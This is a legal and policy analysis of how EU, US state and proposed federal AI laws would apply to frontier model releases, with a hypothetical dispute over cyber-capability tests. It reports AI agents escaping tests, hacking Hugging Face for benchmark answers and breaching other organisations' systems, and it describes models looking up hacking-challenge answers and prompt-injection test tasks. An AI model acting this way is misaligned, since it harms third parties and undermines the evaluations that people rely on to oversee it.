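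The first major test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from safety tests. OpenAI's models apparently attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the benchmark they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases of Claude models breaking into other organisations' systems (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also sent the Commission a report about agents that had hijacked a German website in the spring (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*).

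The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, but the EU defines serious incidents more broadly. Its AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model among them, including cyberattacks, apparently even if nobody is hurt.

In October the Commission sent each company two requests for more information, and it received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a formal investigation or found a breach.

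### Whether the research exemption applies

The companies' most obvious defence is that the incidents happened during research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

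The official's argument is hard to find in the Act's text. The exemption depends mainly on whether the developer has released the model, not on where the model's effects occur. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is not obviously such a test.

The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which covers risks from a model's development. Its guidelines treat every version that a developer builds from one main training run as the same model. If a model that escaped was a new version of one already on sale in Europe, its developer already had that duty. A developer could reply that a newly trained model is exempt until its release, so the result may depend on which models took part in each test.

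The timing could also help OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack came in July, a few weeks before the European Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission intends to fine developers that were not fully compliant on August 2, 2026. OpenAI might argue that any breach was over by then. The Commission would have to show that a breach, such as an inadequate risk assessment, had continued.

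### Why Congress cannot preempt European law

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Because the Supremacy Clause does not apply to EU law, a company would keep its duties under the AI Act for any model it offered there, even if the FRONTIER Act ended its duty to publish a framework under SB 53. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and he could threaten retaliation. That might persuade the Commission to enforce the AI Act less strictly, but the duties would remain until the EU changed them.

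Federal law can still make it impossible for a company to do business in Europe. If Congress forbade developers to show foreign governments the results of bioweapons tests and the AI Office demanded those results, a company could not obey both while selling its model in the EU. The export controls of June 2026 went further by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The United States can therefore keep an American model out of Europe, but it cannot exempt a model sold there from EU rules.

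### Whether the stricter rule spreads

A company that develops one model for both markets has good reason to write one framework for it. Testing the model twice would be expensive, and customers might ask why Europeans had better protection. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation, has published a template for such a framework, based mainly on the EU's Code and to a lesser extent on companies' existing policies.

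A combined framework could also give European promises legal force in California. Suppose a company promises independent testing of its biggest models to satisfy the Code, and includes the promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it then releases a model in the United States without that testing, California's attorney general can sue. The company could avoid this by limiting the promise to models it offers in Europe. SB 53 would probably not make promises about the 3 × 10^25 model enforceable, because a California framework only has to cover models above 10^26.

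The European and New York rules are each stricter on some points. According to CSIS, the Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, while New York usually allows 72 hours. A company with a single reporting team would probably follow the European deadline if its model disabled a power grid and New York's if stolen weights led to a death.

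Some evidence suggests that European rules have already influenced companies' frameworks. The Code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, which the American state laws do not cover. In September 2025, two months after the final Code was published, Google added a harmful manipulation threshold to its framework and did not limit it to Europe. The timing suggests that the Code influenced the change, but Google presented it as building on its own research. The nuclear and radiological tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is weaker evidence of European influence, because both SB 53 and the Code cover those weapons.

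CSIS argues that the American and European approaches developed together, often with the same people involved, and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the Code. Leading companies also had safety frameworks before the Code existed. No developer appears to have acknowledged changing or delaying a model worldwide because of the 10^25 threshold.

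Companies can instead keep a model out of Europe. The Commission accepts this if a developer excludes the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". Another company that built the model into a product for Europeans would take on the developer's duties. In 2024, after complaining about unpredictable regulation, Meta used a licence to withhold the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models from people and companies based in the EU. Its main concern was data protection law, not the compute threshold. Anthropic's delay in offering the Commission access to Mythos is weaker evidence that companies keep models out of Europe, since Anthropic was restricting the model to selected partners everywhere.

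Withholding a model from Europe is easiest when Europe is a small part of the developer's business or the European rule is unusually expensive to follow. For a company that already publishes a framework and tests its models, meeting the Code probably costs much less than giving up European customers. The Code's safety procedures therefore seem more likely to spread beyond Europe than a European order to restrict or recall a model, because the company could obey such an order in Europe and keep selling the model in the United States.

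## How a dispute over one model's release would be decided

A developer preparing to release a model may have to reconcile a federal test, an outside audit, its own framework and the laws of several states. The following case is hypothetical.

A hypothetical American company has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. The company had $2 billion in revenue last year. Over the past 36 months, it had $5.5 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI. In its framework, the company promises to give only vetted customers access to a model's hacking abilities if the model can take over a small business's computer network without human help. CAISI tests the model under a voluntary agreement and finds its cyber capability below the level of concern. An outside auditor then concludes that the model has crossed the framework's threshold. The company prefers CAISI's result and plans to release the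 model to everyone on January 20, 2027, without the restriction.

### January 2027, with no new federal statute

The model's compute and the company's revenue are each four times the states' thresholds. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law therefore all cover the company as a large developer. The Illinois law's framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, so no state yet requires the audit. These conclusions follow from the statutes and do not depend on either test.

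Neither CAISI's result nor the auditor's is binding. California and New York can penalise the company for failing to follow its framework, so a judge would decide whether the model had met the framework's description. If the restriction applied whenever a model *can* take over a network, the judge would weigh both tests as evidence. If it applied only once the company's safety committee *determined* that a model could, the company would have a strong defence, because its committee had not done so. If the framework promised to accept the auditor's finding, the company would almost certainly lose.

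The company would run a legal risk if it publicised only the favourable result. SB 53 requires it to summarise, in its risk report, the assessments it carried out under its framework and how much outsiders took part. If the audit was one of those assessments, omitting it would break the law. Announcing that federal testers had found no serious danger, without mentioning the audit, might also be materially misleading.

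Under settled law, the company faces no conflicting duties. CAISI's finding does not require it to release the model or forbid it to limit the hacking abilities to vetted customers, so it could satisfy everyone by adding that restriction. It is also settled that the state laws do not obstruct the purpose of a federal statute on frontier AI, because no such statute exists.

California's attorney general would normally sue in state court. The company could argue in its defence that federal law preempts the state law, but that is usually not enough to move a case to federal court. State judges must apply federal law, and the US Supreme Court can review their decisions on it. The company could instead ask a federal court to block the state officials before they acted, though it would have little basis for that request.

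No court has interpreted such a framework, so any claim about how a judge would read this one is a prediction. The penalties would also be small. If each state treated the release as a single first violation, the company would owe at most $2 million, about nine hours of its revenue.

The company might even avoid a violation by raising its threshold on January 19 to cover only attacks on well-defended networks. SB 53 would give it until February 18 to publish the change. Doing this just after an adverse audit would look bad, but California's law probably allows it.

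### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Suppose instead that Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act and all its duties were in force. The company would barely be in the top tier. If its revenue over the 36 months had been 10% lower, at $4.95 billion, it would not have needed an IVO.

The company would need both the yearly compliance audit and an IVO's assessment, and the two could differ. The IVO might agree that the model had crossed the threshold but still find the risk acceptable. The company would then have broken its own framework by releasing the model, even though the model met the federal acceptability standard. CAISI has no role in the bill, so its result would again be only evidence.

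The text from the US House of Representatives would let the federal attorney general seek an injunction as well as a penalty, so a judge could order the company to restrict the model. SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The federal penalty could reach $1 million for each day of violation, or about 18% of this company's average daily revenue. The company would therefore have much more reason to follow its framework.

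Raising the threshold the day before release would also help the company less, because the IVO would assess the new framework and could find it inadequate. But the bill does not clearly require a developer to follow an IVO's recommendations, so the company might still be able to release the model after an adverse report.

The federal bill covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and it also covers help in developing a cyber weapon, which SB 53 omits. If the company's threshold had concerned help for human hackers, the company could have argued in California that SB 53 did not cover that part of its framework, but it could not make that argument under the federal bill.

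Whether California and New York could still enforce their framework duties would depend on how courts read the bill's ban on "new" state obligations. This company would have nearly the same duty under federal law, so the answer would mainly affect who could sue. California's attorney general could opt in and sue under the Act, but the federal attorney general could take over the dispute.

### The Act as a floor

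A floor would leave the federal duties in place, so the dispute over the January release would probably end the same way. The floor would have more effect on what states could do next.

Suppose California responded by requiring large developers to follow an auditor's finding unless a court overturned it. The bill as introduced would bar this rule because it creates a new obligation concerning outside audits. If federal law set only a floor, the rule would probably survive, because it is clearly more protective than a federal law that may let developers ignore the finding. The company would then have to follow the auditor's measurement and could not choose CAISI's instead.

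This is a prediction, since Trahan has not released the text.

| | No new federal statute | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Act as a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which laws cover the release? | California and New York; Illinois in part | The Act's top tier; state framework duties may not survive | The Act's top tier and more protective state laws |
| Whose measurement counts? | Neither is binding; a judge applies the framework's wording | The same, but an IVO also judges the safeguards | The same, unless a state makes an auditor's finding binding |
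| Do any duties conflict? | No | No; the company can restrict the model | Probably not |
| Who decides? | A state court, if a state attorney general sues | A court, if the federal attorney general or an opted-in state one sues; the commerce secretary in an emergency | The same, and state courts under surviving state laws |
| What is clear? | Coverage, and that CAISI's result does not override state law | Coverage, and the power to seek an injunction | Only the general aim of preserving stricter state laws |
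| What is a prediction? | How a judge would read the framework | The meaning of "new", and whether an IVO's advice is binding | Which state laws would count as more protective |

### A federal contract that requires secrecy

Suppose a federal contract forbids the company to disclose CAISI's result, but California requires it in the public risk report. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lets developers redact information to protect national security or to comply with federal law. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A contract is not a law, so the company might need a national security reason to redact the result. If it had none, SB 53's clause on federal contracts would probably still excuse the company from publishing the result, because doing so would break the contract.

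New York's law has no such clause. Under settled law, a federal statute on classified information would override New York's law if it required the secrecy. A contract term alone is a weaker basis for overriding it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a federal contract for military helicopters to displace state damages law, but it relied on the special federal interest in buying military equipment. A routine confidentiality term in a testing agreement probably would not have the same effect.

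The secrecy would cover only CAISI's result. If the audit was part of the company's own assessment, the company would still have to report the auditor's finding, so the public would see the auditor's unfavourable result but not CAISI's favourable one. The company might then want the secrecy lifted more than California would.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could delay its report while it supplied the model confidentially for security reasons, but not after releasing it publicly. It could still redact CAISI's result if it sent the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A federal floor might leave a stricter state disclosure rule in place, but the company would not have to follow that rule where federal law required secrecy.

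### A state ban on a model that federal testers cleared

Suppose New York bans the release of any model that can take over a network without human help. The ban would cover the model if the auditor is right, but not if CAISI is.

Without a new federal statute, CAISI's result would not override the ban, because Congress has not given CAISI the power to authorise releases. A New York court would decide whether the ban covered the company's model, and the company could still use the result as evidence that it did not.

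The company could also argue that the ban burdened interstate commerce too heavily. Such claims are hard to win, but this one would be stronger than a challenge to current frontier AI laws, so the result is difficult to predict.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the case could depend on how the ban is worded. The bill would preempt a new requirement to get a state-approved assessor's certificate before release, because it lists such approvals under outside auditing. It does not list a flat ban, which would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving. The company might argue that the bill's emergency orders are meant to be the only way to halt a dangerous model, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes them as the exclusive means for "any federal actor", which does not include New York.

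New York would also have better evidence than usual, because the company would have to publish a redacted copy of its federal audit. The state could use the auditor's finding to argue that the ban applied, although the Act would bar it from newly requiring its own audit.

A flat ban would probably survive under a floor too. The company's best reply might be that hospitals and other potential victims could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. If so, the ban might make people less safe, and whoever applied the "more protective" test would have to weigh how much the model helps defenders against how much it helps attackers.

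### A federal order that no state wants

Suppose the commerce secretary decides to halt the model despite CAISI's result, and no state objects to its release. If the secretary's order is valid, the states' views would not matter, because it is settled law that a state cannot authorise what a valid federal order forbids. But the order might not be valid.

Without a new statute, the secretary would probably use export controls, as he did against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company could sue, but the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. The company would probably have to argue that the secretary had exceeded his authority or violated the Constitution.

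In practice the company would probably negotiate, as Anthropic did. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. During those weeks, the operative standard was whatever would satisfy the officials, and another company might learn what that was only through the talks.

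The FRONTIER Act would make CAISI's result more useful to the company. At a hearing, the secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. If the secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the department would have to apply them to the model before issuing a final order. But a provisional order would not need this assessment and could last 45 days before a court could consider most objections. If all the company's revenue depended on the model, those 45 days could cost it about $250 million.

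The federal district court in Washington might overturn a final order if the secretary ignored CAISI's result without explanation. If he explained why he found the auditor's test more realistic, the court would probably uphold the order. A floor would affect only state law, so it would not change any of this.

### Two tests with different results

CAISI and the auditor might disagree because one of them gave the model more attempts, more time or better tools. There appears to be no public case in which two official evaluators reached opposite verdicts on the same frontier model and scores from both are available. The closest recent example is a joint evaluation whose two tests suggested different conclusions.

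In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used to test GPT-6 Astra. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is for a model to run its own code on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest models did it for an average of 20 flaws.

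The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and contained an attack route that was put there deliberately.

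A model like Kimi K3 would probably exceed the threshold on the network test in the hypothetical company's framework. It would fall below the threshold under a framework that required it to run its own code in ExploitBench, and both results could be accurate.

Two evaluators can disagree even on the same test if they give the model different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing the network attack on each attempt, and CAISI gives it one attempt while the auditor gives it ten. CAISI has a 90% chance of seeing no success, and the auditor has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. The chance that both happen, so that the evaluators disagree about the same model, is about 59%. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%.

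Test scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to work. UK AISI found that models kept progressing through a simulated attack as testers let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens. Extra tools can inflate scores. CAISI caught models with internet access looking up answers to hacking challenges, although it could confirm that this explained a success in only 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark.

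Evaluators can also define success differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise by eight countries and the European Commission on how to test AI agents. In some tasks, an agent doing harmless work came across a hidden malicious instruction. The agent failed if it either obeyed the instruction or refused to do the harmless work. An evaluator interested only in preventing harm might have passed an agent that refused.

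*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that a result cannot be reliably interpreted unless the evaluator specifies which attacker the test represents. CAISI might have assumed an amateur who gives up after one failure, while the auditor might have assumed a criminal group that can try hundreds of times. The auditor's assumption seems to fit the company's promise better, because the framework is about what the model *can* do, and someone attacking a small business can usually try again.

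If the framework did not specify one of these assumptions, a judge in January 2027 would have to choose between them, probably after hearing experts from both sides. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to set a minimum number of attempts for IVOs' assessments, but would not require it. If federal standards were a floor, a state rule requiring more attempts than the federal one would probably count as more protective, since extra attempts make it harder to miss a dangerous ability.

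The company could have avoided much of the dispute by specifying the number of attempts, the tools and the type of attacker in its framework. If the framework had required ten attempts, for example, CAISI's single attempt would have been nearly irrelevant.
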